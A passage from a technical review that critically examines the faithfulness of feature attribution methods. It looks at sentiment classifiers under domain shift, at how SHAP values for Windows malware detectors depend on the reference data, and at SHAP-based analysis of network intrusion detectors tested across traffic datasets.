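DeepLift's faithfulness score was better out of domain, but masking random words also had more effect there. DeepLift's advantage over random masking did not change, so the better score doesn't show that its explanations became more faithful.

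The same thing happened across much of the study. Five methods and 12 out-of-domain pairs give 60 comprehensiveness scores, of which 41 are higher than the same method's in-domain score. After subtracting the random score, only 21 are higher, 31 are lower and 8 are unchanged. These counts are calculated from scores rounded to two decimals, so some of the smallest changes may be due to rounding. Sufficiency can mislead in the same way. Scaled attention for the Yelp classifier rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but the random score rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the margin shrank from 0.09 to 0.04.

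Some methods did no better than a random ranking. When the classifier trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, the random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, the same as gradient times input. DeepLift scored 0.25, plain attention 0.22 and Integrated Gradients 0.29. Scaled attention scored 0.51. It had the highest average score on both measures for every combination of training and test data, but it fell slightly below random on sufficiency when the Yelp classifier was given only the top 2% of an SST sentence, which is at most one word.

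Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method out of domain only if it beats the random ranking, and taking a larger margin to mean greater faithfulness. But the result can depend on how the margin is measured. If DeepLift's scores are divided by the random scores instead of having them subtracted, its faithfulness falls from 1.33 on Yelp to 1.24 on SST and 1.21 on IMDB.

### What masking does to a review

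A random ranking's comprehensiveness mostly measures how sensitive the classifier is to losing words. This sensitivity should change with the data, at least because half of a 17-token sentence contains much less text than half of a long IMDB review. The formula may add to the effect, since it counts drops in probability but sets rises to zero. Suppose masking random words lowers the probability by 0.1 on half of the reviews and raises it by 0.1 on the other half. The average change is zero, but the average comprehensiveness before rescaling is 0.05. A classifier whose output fluctuates more on unfamiliar text would therefore get a higher score there, even if the average change is zero. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which measures the faithfulness of explanations for language models after removing some of their layers, allows negative scores, so a reader can see when a model became more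 confident without its supposedly important words.

A review with masked words, like an image with deleted pixels, is also an unusual input, even when the original review is in-domain. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) measured how masking words changes a classifier's internal representation of a text, and found that the representations of masked texts lie outside the region that normal text occupies. It warns against using scores based on masking to compare models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked contexts during training. BERT saw masked words during pretraining, but then learned to classify sentiment from complete reviews.

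Comparing an attribution ranking with a random ranking helps, because both mask the same number of words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives some support for this. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.658 when words were deleted but 0.584 when a mask token replaced them. KernelSHAP, LIME and a third method that tests groups of words beat the random ranking in both cases. The comparison doesn't fully correct for the effects of masking, because masking all the opinion words in a review leaves a different kind of fragment from masking a random selection, and that difference may also affect the classifier's output.

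### Do the classifiers rely on the same words?

Chrysostomou and Aletras also explained the same reviews with classifiers trained on different datasets. For "Work great and sound good", a review of a musical instrument, scaled attention highlighted "sound good" for the two classifiers trained on music-related reviews, but mostly "Work great" for the one trained on grocery reviews.

The classifiers' apparent agreement depends heavily on the attribution method. For the top 20% of tokens, Integrated Gradients gives overlaps of 0.62 to 0.74 between the in-domain classifier and one trained on another dataset. Scaled attention gives 0.27 to 0.54 and DeepLift 0.16 to 0.34, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for random rankings. The high figures for Integrated Gradients could partly reflect the pretrained BERT that all the classifiers started from, so they are weak evidence that the classifiers learned the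 same thing from sentiment training.

The low figures need a different comparison, because training the same classifier twice can also change its explanations. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary classifiers that differed only in their random initial parameters. The top 25% of tokens by scaled attention had a Jaccard similarity (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set) of 0.33 to 0.44, which for sets of equal size is a top-k overlap of about 0.50 to 0.61. The two studies used different cut-offs, but much of the apparent effect of changing the training data may be ordinary variation between training runs.

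### Classifiers that see only the selected words

Select-then-predict models avoid some of the difficulty of measuring faithfulness. An extractor selects words from the text and a classifier receives only those words, so the explanation is faithful in the sense that it includes every word the classifier received. However, the extractor reads the whole review, and nothing explains its choice of words. Lei and colleagues proposed the first version for text in 2016, according to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025). They trained the extractor to choose words that help the classifier.

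Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such models, HardKuma and FRESH. HardKuma trains its extractor and classifier together, and in their tests it used a small recurrent network. FRESH takes the words that an attribution method ranks highest for an existing classifier, then trains a new BERT classifier on those words alone. FRESH kept 20% of the tokens for SST and the Amazon datasets, 10% for Yelp and 2% for IMDB.

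HardKuma's macro-F1 did not differ significantly from that of a recurrent network trained on full reviews in 9 of the 12 out-of-domain pairs. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that such models can be used out of domain without a large loss of performance. But a test on five runs per model can miss a substantial difference. HardKuma trained on SST scored 65.7 on IMDB, against 71.9 for the full-text network, but the difference was not significant because HardKuma's scores had a standard deviation of 15.1. On another of the nine pairs, from IMDB to Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text network 41.0, both below the score of about 50 expected from random guessing, while BERT scored 91.0 using the full reviews.

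FRESH matched full-text BERT by the same test in 5 of the 12 pairs, and only when scaled attention or DeepLift was used to choose the words. When trained on groceries and tested on instruments, it scored 63.6 with DeepLift, close to full-text BERT's 64.5. When trained on Yelp and tested on SST, it scored 59.3 with scaled attention, compared with 86.8 for full-text BERT and 67.2 to 69.8 with the other four attribution methods. Yet scaled attention had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the five methods on that pair.

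Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do not reliably show which words a new classifier can use. Across the 18 combinations of training and test data, there were only four cases in which either measure correlated significantly with FRESH's performance. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports a similar result for words that people had marked as reasons for a label. Highly informative words were not likely to help a model classify the text correctly.

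### Later text and larger models

The results may not extend to data whose features change more, because the shift between these datasets was sometimes very mild. All six contain reviews, and words such as "good" and "terrible" mean much the same in each. BERT trained on IMDB scored 91.1 on IMDB and 91.0 on Yelp.

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, studied news articles and fact-checking as well as reviews. They trained classifiers on older text and tested them on text from the same source, covering the same period and two later ones. They also divided each method's score by the random score. Scaled attention was again the most reliable and scored more than 2.16 times random on both measures in every Yelp period. LIME and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, did not beat random on Yelp.

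Faithfulness did not consistently change with performance. Macro-F1 fell over time on AG News and two Amazon datasets, but on AG News sufficiency fell to match only for gradient times input. The attribution methods also performed differently in FRESH than on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Zhao and colleagues concluded that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness, whether or not the test data come from the training period.

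Researchers have since applied similar tests to larger language models, but none seems to have repeated the comparison across review datasets. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tests attributions for Llama on film reviews, and controls how much text remains to compare methods more fairly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tests across datasets, but it studies explanations that the models write themselves. Training the models to name the important words on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, raised faithfulness by 0.072 on a dataset of sentence pairs and by 0.044 on AG News. These results are encouraging for self-explanations, but they don't show whether a computed attribution such as SHAP would transfer.

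Outside text, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied a fraud detector as transactions changed over time. Ozechi tested each explanation by replacing its top five features with their median values and measuring how much the detector's score changed. Explanations from an older detector still identified features that mattered to a retrained one, but they were consistently less faithful than new explanations. The gap was stable over time, which suggests that replacing the detector mattered more than further drift.

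### Training classifiers for more stable explanations

If explanations get worse on new data, one response is to change how the classifier learns. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) trains a second image classifier to recognise a confounding feature, and penalises the main classifier when its GradCAM maps resemble the second one's. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a mask alongside the classifier to keep its attention on the object, and reports better performance under domain shift and more faithful explanations. Text models can be trained so that their attributions match words that people highlighted. *ER-Test* (2022) tests such models on unseen datasets, but it checks whether their predictions generalise, which doesn't guarantee that their explanations stay faithful.

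REGEX, a method by Li, He and colleagues, needs no human highlights. It trains BERT to give stable outputs when its inputs change slightly, masks the words with the lowest Integrated Gradients scores, and pushes the model's attention towards those scores. They tested it on the same six review datasets. For the Yelp-trained classifier, DeepLift's margin over random in comprehensiveness rose from 0.04 on all three test sets to 0.53 on Yelp, 0.39 on SST and 0.57 on IMDB (margins again calculated by subtraction).

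That is a large improvement, but the abstract's claim of gains "in all settings" is too strong. When the classifier trained on groceries was tested on instruments, REGEX lowered the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients from 0.30 to 0.16. Some of the gains in sufficiency have little to do with the attribution method. On the instrument dataset's own test set, DeepLift's sufficiency rose from 0.21 to 0.82, but a random baseline's rose from 0.16 to 0.52, perhaps because REGEX trains on partly masked text. Compared with ordinary training, REGEX also reduced macro-F1 in 9 of the 12 out-of-domain pairs, by at most 3.6 points. REGEX changes the classifier, so it can't make explanations of an existing one more faithful.

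Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, instead train for consistency between sources directly. Their method, DRE, blends two images that have the same label but come from different sources, $x$ and $x'$. If $g$ is the explanation and $\tau$ the share of the first image, training encourages

$$g\bigl(\tau x+(1-\tau)x'\bigr)\approx \tau\,g(x)+(1-\tau)\,g(x')$$

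An explanation that credits every pixel equally would satisfy this trivially, so DRE also penalises explanations that spread their scores widely.

They tested DRE on wildlife photographs from four camera locations, leaving one location out of training at a time. With ordinary training, the insertion score of GradCAM explanations averaged 0.778 on the training locations and 0.584 on the one left out. DRE raised the score on the left-out location to 0.644 and accuracy there from 46.1% to 53.0%. The main results don't include a random ranking for comparison, so the drop from 0.778 to 0.584 is as hard to interpret as the rises on reviews. The gain in accuracy is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on how one measures an explanation.

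DRE also made explanations much more consistent on unfamiliar locations, but it was trained to optimise the same measure. That measure is not enough, as an experiment on another image collection shows. A version of DRE that kept the penalty on spread-out explanations but dropped the consistency requirement still improved consistency by 63.6% over ordinary training, while its insertion score fell from 0.758 to 0.698 and its accuracy from 74.6% to 71.2%.

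## Windows malware: how the reference data change a SHAP value

The experiments on reviews kept the classifier fixed and changed the text. A SHAP value can also change when the classifier and the input both stay the same, because SHAP takes the values of missing features from the reference data. Mohseni and colleagues, who studied detectors of Windows malware, prove that one variant of SHAP can count a feature towards malware with one set of reference data and against it with another, even if the detector ignores the feature. They didn't test that reversal in their experiments, and the most common SHAP software avoids it by using a different variant. That variant's values also depend on the reference data, but only for features the detector uses.

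### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Windows programs are stored in the Portable Executable format. Many detectors compute features from the file without running it: how often each byte value occurs (the byte histogram), how random the bytes look (the byte entropy), the text strings, the header, the sections, and the functions that the program imports from Windows. These features depend on each other. For example, packing compresses or encrypts a program's contents, which are restored only when it runs. This raises the entropy, flattens the histogram and hides most of the strings.

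SHAP needs $v_x(S)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Interventional SHAP fills in the missing features from the reference data without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v_x^{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad v_x^{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

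Here $f$ is the detector, $X$ is a random file from the reference data, and $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. Suppose the entropy of a packed file is known and its histogram is missing. Interventional SHAP draws histograms from all the reference files, while conditional SHAP draws them mostly from other packed files. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

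Researchers don't agree on which variant is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional variant as standard, but *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) points out that the most common software packages use the interventional one. Interventional values are much easier to compute, because conditional values require estimating how every group of features depends on the others. This is hard with many features, since few reference files will match the known values closely.

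### Files that could not exist

Interventional SHAP takes some groups of features from one file and the rest from another file chosen independently. The first of four lemmas in the paper by Mohseni and colleagues states that if the groups depend on each other, these hybrids have a different distribution from real files. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how far the joint distribution of two groups is from what it would be if they were independent, and is zero only when they are. The detector therefore has to score unfamiliar inputs, as an image classifier does when a test deletes pixels.

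Some hybrids are impossible. If half of a file's bytes are zeros, its entropy can be at most about 5 of the possible 8 bits per byte, so no file can combine that histogram with an entropy of 7.9. But for dependent features in general, the lemma shows only that hybrids occur in the wrong proportions, not that any are impossible. Suppose 90% of packed files and 10% of unpacked files have few strings. Mixing features will produce too many packed files with plenty of strings, but such files do exist. How much the wrong proportions matter depends on how the detector treats the unusual combinations.

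A third variant, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls joint-marginal, draws each missing feature separately. This also breaks the dependence among the missing features, making the hybrids even less realistic. The analysts in that study still rated it the clearest variant, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible to people, not that they are faithful to the classifier.

### Credit for features the detector ignores

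Conditional SHAP avoids most unrealistic files but can give credit to features that have no effect on the output. Suppose three features each show whether a file is packed, and the detector uses only one of them. For a packed file, its output is 0.6 above average. In each order in which SHAP can add the features, the first one establishes that the file is packed and receives the whole 0.6, while the other two receive nothing. Each feature comes first in one third of the orders, so each gets 0.2 on average, including the two that the detector doesn't use.

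With $m$ such features, Mohseni and colleagues show that each gets

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{m}\bigl(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr)$$

Adding more redundant features can therefore push the feature that the detector uses out of the top ten, even though the detector hasn't changed. The total for the group stays at 0.6, so an analyst who adds up the scores of related features can still see the effect of packing. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues note in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) that grouping features can make attributions more stable.

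An ignored feature doesn't have to be an exact copy to get credit. Suppose the detector's output is $g(B)$, which depends only on feature $B$, and the file also has a feature $R$ with the value $r$. The conditional value of $R$ is

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

Conditional SHAP gives $R$ credit whenever knowing it changes the expected output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit, which left less for the other features. Chen and colleagues think this could be useful for revealing that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded.

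### The same file with opposite signs

The formula for $\phi_R$ contains an average over the reference data, so its sign can change when the data do. Suppose a detector outputs $B$, which is 1 for files that look packed and 0 for the rest. It ignores $R$, which is 1 for files with few imports. Two made-up datasets of 100 files each have the following mix:

| Files | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
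| Packed, few imports | 45 | 10 |
| Not packed, few imports | 5 | 40 |
| Packed, many imports | 5 | 40 |
| Not packed, many imports | 45 | 10 |

Half of the files in each dataset are packed. Among files with few imports, however, 90% are packed in dataset 1 and only 20% in dataset 2. Now take a packed file with few imports, so that $B=1$ and $R=1$. The expected outputs and the resulting SHAP values are:

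| | Interventional, either dataset | Conditional, dataset 1 | Conditional, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only $R$ known | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected output, only $B$ known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of $R$ | 0 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| SHAP value of $B$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

With dataset 1, revealing $R$ first raises the expected output by 0.4, and revealing it after $B$ changes nothing, so the SHAP value of $R$ is the average, 0.20. With dataset 2, revealing $R$ first lowers the expected output by 0.3, and revealing it after $B$ again changes nothing, so the SHAP value is −0.15. In both cases, $B$ gets the rest of the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.5.

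Adding or removing imports would not affect the detector's output. The negative value correctly reflects dataset 2, where files with few imports are less likely to be packed, but an analyst might misread it as meaning that having few imports makes the file look safer to the detector. Checking each feature separately would not reveal that the datasets differ, because each dataset contains 50 packed files and 50 files with few imports.

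Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an earlier example in which the two features are always equal, which raises the 0.9 to 1. The feature the model ignores then gets 0.25, the same as the feature it uses. Mohseni and colleagues add that the sign can reverse between datasets.

### Interventional values also depend on the data

Interventional SHAP gives $R$ a value of zero with both datasets, but only because the detector ignores $R$. It gives $B$ a value of 0.50 with both because half of the files in each are packed. If 80% of the reference files were packed, $B$ would get 0.20.

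In the first section's spam filter, an email's three links likewise scored 1.6 or −0.8, depending on the average number of links in the reference data. Chen and colleagues note that the formula used there, weight times (value − average), gives the interventional values of any linear model, whether or not the features are independent. The sign can therefore reverse even for a feature that the classifier uses. Both values are correct because SHAP explains a prediction in contrast to a set of background points (*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, 2021), and three links is above the average for the first set of emails but below the average for the second.

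In a linear model, changing the reference data shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every input, here −2.4, so an analyst can calculate the shift from the two means and subtract it. In a tree ensemble, the shift can differ from file to file because the effect of one feature depends on the others.

The mix of classes in the reference data also changes the average output from which both variants start. Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.95. If the average score over the reference files is 0.50, the attributions sum to 0.45. If most of the reference files are malicious and the average is 0.85, they sum to 0.10. Smaller SHAP values on a dataset with more malware therefore don't show that the detector relies less on its features.

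*RelShap* (2026) considers the difference between using the training data and the full dataset as reference data negligible, as long as their distributions match. It warns that reference data very different from the training data can badly distort explanations. The study excludes such shifts, which are likely in comparisons between malware datasets.

Even two random samples of files from the same dataset will give slightly different SHAP values when used as the reference data. The SHAP library's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random data points as the reference for tree models. Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error of the estimate is typically inversely proportional to the number of data points. Suppose a linear detector gives entropy a weight of 2, and entropy has a standard deviation of 1 across files. The standard error of entropy's attribution is then 0.20 with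 100 reference files and 0.06 with 1,000. With 100 files from each dataset, a difference of 0.1 between two datasets could easily be due to sampling alone.

### Experiments on three malware datasets

Mohseni and colleagues trained detectors on EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, three public datasets of features from Windows files. They used LightGBM and XGBoost, which both build ensembles of decision trees, and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file above a random benign one.

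| Detector | EMBER-2018 | EMBER-2024 | BODMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| XGBoost | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.996 |

They argue that, because the detectors are accurate, any later change in attribution must come from the explanation settings. That doesn't follow, because accurate detectors can rely on different features, as with the dogs and birds in the first section. A change in attribution may therefore reflect a change in the detector, even if its accuracy stays the same.

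To test whether the features are independent, Mohseni and colleagues averaged the absolute correlations between pairs of feature groups in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. Byte histograms, strings and byte entropy formed a cluster in both datasets, with weaker links to sections and headers. The cluster was stronger in BODMAS. This supports their claim that SHAP's two variants will differ on such data, but it can't show whether a conditional SHAP value would reverse, because absolute values omit the sign of each correlation. A reversal like the one in the example with few imports requires that sign to change. There, the correlation between $B$ and $R$ is 0.8 in dataset 1 and −0.6 in dataset 2, and both would appear as strong dependence.

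For EMBER-2024, Mohseni and colleagues used a different measure, interaction information, which compares the combined information from two feature groups with the information from each separately. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the data directories (a table of where structures lie in the file), the header, the digital signature and the imports. The researchers conclude that these groups are informative in combination, and that interventional SHAP will therefore produce unrealistic files.

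That conclusion needs more evidence, because independent features can still have high interaction information. Suppose two features are independent coin flips, and the label is 1 when they differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it, so the interaction information is one bit. Yet mixing flips from different files produces only realistic combinations. The groups in EMBER-2024 probably do depend on each other, but the reason to think so is that they describe the same files. Because the measure changed, the results also can't show whether EMBER-2024 has less redundancy than the other two datasets.

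### Did adding copies change the detector?

In the remaining experiment, Mohseni and colleagues tested how credit divides between redundant features by adding exact copies of features to EMBER-2018 and measuring how much attribution the originals lost. When they added one copy of each of 20 features, the total attribution of the originals in the LightGBM detector fell from 4.08 to 2.061, and the copies received 2.262. The originals lost 49.5% of their attribution, close to the 50% that the formula for conditional SHAP predicts.

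The losses matched the formula less closely when the number of copies varied from 0 to 100. The formula predicts a 99% loss for a feature with 100 copies, but the losses for LightGBM levelled off between 40% and 50%. The average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost, whose median loss was only 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution, while others briefly gained some.

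Mohseni and colleagues' account of their results suggests that the detector changed, although they say they held it fixed so that only the explanation could change. They explain the plateau for LightGBM by saying that extra copies enter few or no splits, the points at which a tree tests a feature. They attribute the erratic results for XGBoost to how it chooses among identical features when it builds its trees. A detector trained before the copies existed could not have split on any of them.

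The SHAP library's TreeExplainer, the usual software for tree ensembles, would also have given the copies zero if the detector had stayed the same. It computes interventional values when the user supplies reference data and otherwise uses a path-dependent method. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the path-dependent method follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that went down it. According to Filom and colleagues, both methods give zero to a feature that no tree splits on.

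Mohseni and colleagues don't name their SHAP estimator. If it was conditional, the copies could have received 2.262 from a fixed detector. Exact conditional SHAP would give each original and its copy the same value, because knowing one reveals the other. The copies received about 10% more than the originals, but estimation error could account for that.

More likely, Mohseni and colleagues refitted the detector after adding the copies, in which case the test doesn't isolate the explanation method. A learner that chose at random between two identical features would use each about half of the time, and a faithful attribution would divide the credit accordingly. The 49.5% would then reflect a change in what the detector uses (question 3), rather than the effect of conditional SHAP on an unchanged detector. They have released their code, so other researchers can check this by comparing the trees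 before and after adding the copies. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because it can stay the same even if the detector changes.

The experiments also don't measure the sign reversal. Measuring it would require explaining the same files with the same detector using conditional SHAP, once with reference data from each of two of the datasets. The duplicate test covers only EMBER-2018. So we know that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen on real malware data or whether they affect features analysts would notice.

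With TreeExplainer, a feature's SHAP value won't reverse sign if no tree splits on that feature. The path-dependent method has other weaknesses, though. Filom and colleagues prove that it estimates neither interventional nor conditional values in general, and that two trees that always give the same output can get different feature rankings. The method also ties the reference data to the model, so using it to compare detectors trained on two malware datasets mixes up questions 3 and 4.

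### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional SHAP is right in principle, and that researchers make it worse by replacing it with better estimates of conditional values. They treat the detector as a device whose inputs cause its output, so one measures an input's effect by setting that input and leaving the others unchanged. In their view, how the features influence each other outside the detector doesn't matter, because changing one input to the detector doesn't change the others.

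The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it tests the detector on inputs that may never occur. Suppose half of all files are packed, and packed files always have few imports while unpacked files never do. Detector 1 flags packed files. Detector 2 flags files that are packed and have few imports. Both give the same result on every real file. For a packed file, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 under either detector. Interventional SHAP gives packing 0.50 and imports 0 under detector 1, but 0.25 each under detector 2. The interventional values differ only because the detectors classify packed files with many imports differently, and the data contain no such files.

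That difference is irrelevant if the analyst wants to learn about existing files. But an attacker might add imports to a packed file, and detector 2 would then miss it while detector 1 would still catch it. A security analyst should therefore care about some of the unrealistic files that interventional SHAP creates. Others, such as a file whose histogram contradicts its entropy, can't exist, so the detector's output on them doesn't matter.

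Chen and colleagues think both variants are useful. They call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". To test the first idea, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value, then set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. That was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change caused by setting that feature to its average. The result does confirm that interventional values show an applicant what would change the bank's decision.

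For the latter idea, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using gene activity from leukaemia patients. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group, and ranked the genes by average SHAP value. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it assigned importance to relevant genes that the Lasso had left out. However, interventional SHAP did about as well with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the SHAP variant.

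Interventional SHAP is better for testing whether a malware detector relies on a particular feature, because an ignored feature gets a value of zero whatever the reference data. Conditional SHAP suits an analyst who wants to know which features indicate malware in a given collection, as long as they treat the answer as specific to that collection. In both cases, the values mean little unless the analyst also reports the SHAP variant and the reference data. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting these details, which would have helped with the duplicate test, whose result is hard to interpret without the estimator's name.

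## Network intrusion detection: SHAP values across traffic datasets

Unlike the malware experiments in the last section, studies of network intrusion detection have trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. Detectors that do well on one traffic dataset usually do badly on the next. SHAP can suggest why, often by pointing to a feature that reflects how researchers set up the test network rather than how attacks work. Removing such features has helped only a little so far. A stable SHAP ranking also doesn't show that a detector will work on another dataset.

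### Flow records and common formats

A network intrusion detector classifies traffic as benign or as an attack. Many detectors work on flow records rather than on packets. A flow is a group of packets with the same two addresses, the same two ports (numbers that direct packets to a program or service) and the same protocol. Its record summarises the packets with features such as their number, total size and timing. The record leaves out what the packets carry, so detectors can also use it on encrypted traffic.

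Researchers build most public datasets by running attacks and ordinary activity on a test network. Each dataset's creators chose their own features, and a detector can't run on data that lack its inputs. Different features also make attributions hard to compare. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) explained detectors for four datasets but couldn't correlate the SHAP rankings, because any two datasets shared fewer than three feature names. Some features differ only in name across datasets. Two of the four datasets, CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, have features produced by the same software, and *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kılıç and Şengül, 2026) matched 80 of them.

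When the features really differ, researchers have to compute new ones from the recorded packets. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability*, compared two common feature sets on three datasets. One has 43 features based on NetFlow, a format widely used in the networking industry, and the other has roughly 80 features from the research tool CICFlowMeter. Detection was more accurate with the NetFlow features.

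The choice of format also changes the number of records and the share that are attacks. The packets in the ToN-IoT dataset became 16.9 million NetFlow records, 64% of them attacks, but only 5.4 million CICFlowMeter records, 53% of them attacks. F1 and average SHAP values both depend on the mix of flows, so they can change with the format even when the traffic comes from the same network.

### Every pairing of four datasets

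Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested seven models on four datasets in the 43-feature NetFlow format, with all attack types merged into one class. They sampled a million flows from each dataset, trained each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all four. Four models learned from labelled flows: two tree ensembles (Extra Tree and Random Forest), a feed-forward neural network and an LSTM (a recurrent network). The other three were anomaly detectors, which learned only from benign traffic and flagged whatever looked different.

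The table gives Extra Tree's F1 scores in percent. The last two rows, calculated from the published class counts, show the share of flows that are attacks and the F1 score of a detector that labels every flow as an attack.

| Trained on | Tested on BoT-IoT | CIC-2018 | ToN-IoT | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.82 | 22.32 | 85.50 | 4.90 |
| CIC-2018 | 0.14 | 84.62 | 62.25 | 0.57 |
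| ToN-IoT | 24.42 | 44.83 | 77.63 | 0.00 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 94.83 | 17.47 | 73.39 | 91.73 |
| Share of attacks | 99.64 | 11.95 | 63.99 | 3.98 |
| Every flow labelled an attack | 99.82 | 21.35 | 78.04 | 7.65 |

No model did well on every dataset. The four supervised models lost 56 points of F1 on average when they were tested on a dataset they had not trained on. Layeghy and Portmann also stress how asymmetric the results are. Extra Tree scored 94.83% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.90% in the opposite direction.

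Much of that asymmetry comes from the class mix. A detector that flags every flow has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of attacks $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. This is 99.82% on BoT-IoT and 7.65% on UNSW-NB15, and Extra Tree scored lower in both directions. Its F1 of 94.83% on BoT-IoT corresponds to finding about 90% of the attacks, since false alarms barely affect the score when only 0.36% of flows are benign. A detector that flagged a random 90% of flows would score about 94.6%, so the high F1 is very weak evidence that anything transferred.

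The supervised models beat the trivial detector in only 14 of their 48 cross-dataset tests. Three of the four supervised models trained on ToN-IoT also scored slightly below the trivial detector when tested on ToN-IoT itself. A detector with a lower F1 can still be more useful than one that flags everything if it raises few false alarms, but we need the false-alarm rate to judge that.

The anomaly detectors lost only 28 points on average, and Layeghy and Portmann conclude that they generalise better. But they started from lower scores, so they had less room to fall. They also used versions of the datasets with equal numbers of benign and attack flows, on which the trivial detector scores 66.7%. The ordinary one-class SVM, one of the three anomaly detectors, scored below that on two of the four datasets even when trained on benign traffic from the same source.

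Two models can score similarly on the dataset they were trained on and still have learned very different things. Random Forest and Extra Tree, trained on UNSW-NB15, scored 92.17% and 91.73% on that dataset. The same two models scored 7.61% and 94.83% on BoT-IoT.

### Did the classifiers predict only one class?

After training on BoT-IoT, Extra Tree, Random Forest and the feed-forward network have identical scores on all three unfamiliar datasets: 22.32% on CIC-2018, 85.50% on ToN-IoT and 4.90% on UNSW-NB15. The three classifiers probably gave nearly all flows the same labels, because their scores would otherwise be very unlikely to match to two decimals on every dataset.

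One explanation is that the models trained on BoT-IoT labelled every flow as an attack, since 99.64% of their training flows were attacks. On BoT-IoT, both tree ensembles got exactly the scores that this would produce. On the other datasets, it would produce scores close to the reported ones, but not identical. The scores would match if attacks made up 12.6% of the test flows in CIC-2018, 74.7% in ToN-IoT and 2.5% in UNSW-NB15. Cleaning the data could have changed the share of attacks, but the sampling that Layeghy and Portmann describe should have preserved it.

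Alternatively, all three classifiers may have learned the same simple rule, which flags some flows but not others. A table of correct and incorrect predictions for each class would show which explanation is right, but Layeghy and Portmann don't publish one. The 0.00% scores are easier to interpret because they mean the classifier found practically no attacks, as happened when Extra Tree was trained on ToN-IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15.

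### A detector with one feature

Layeghy and Portmann used SHAP to find out why some pairings worked and others failed. One feature stood out: MAX_TTL, the highest time to live (TTL) among a flow's packets. TTL is a counter that the sender's system sets and each router along the way reduces by one. MAX_TTL therefore depends mostly on which machine sent the traffic and how far away it was, rather than on what the traffic was for.

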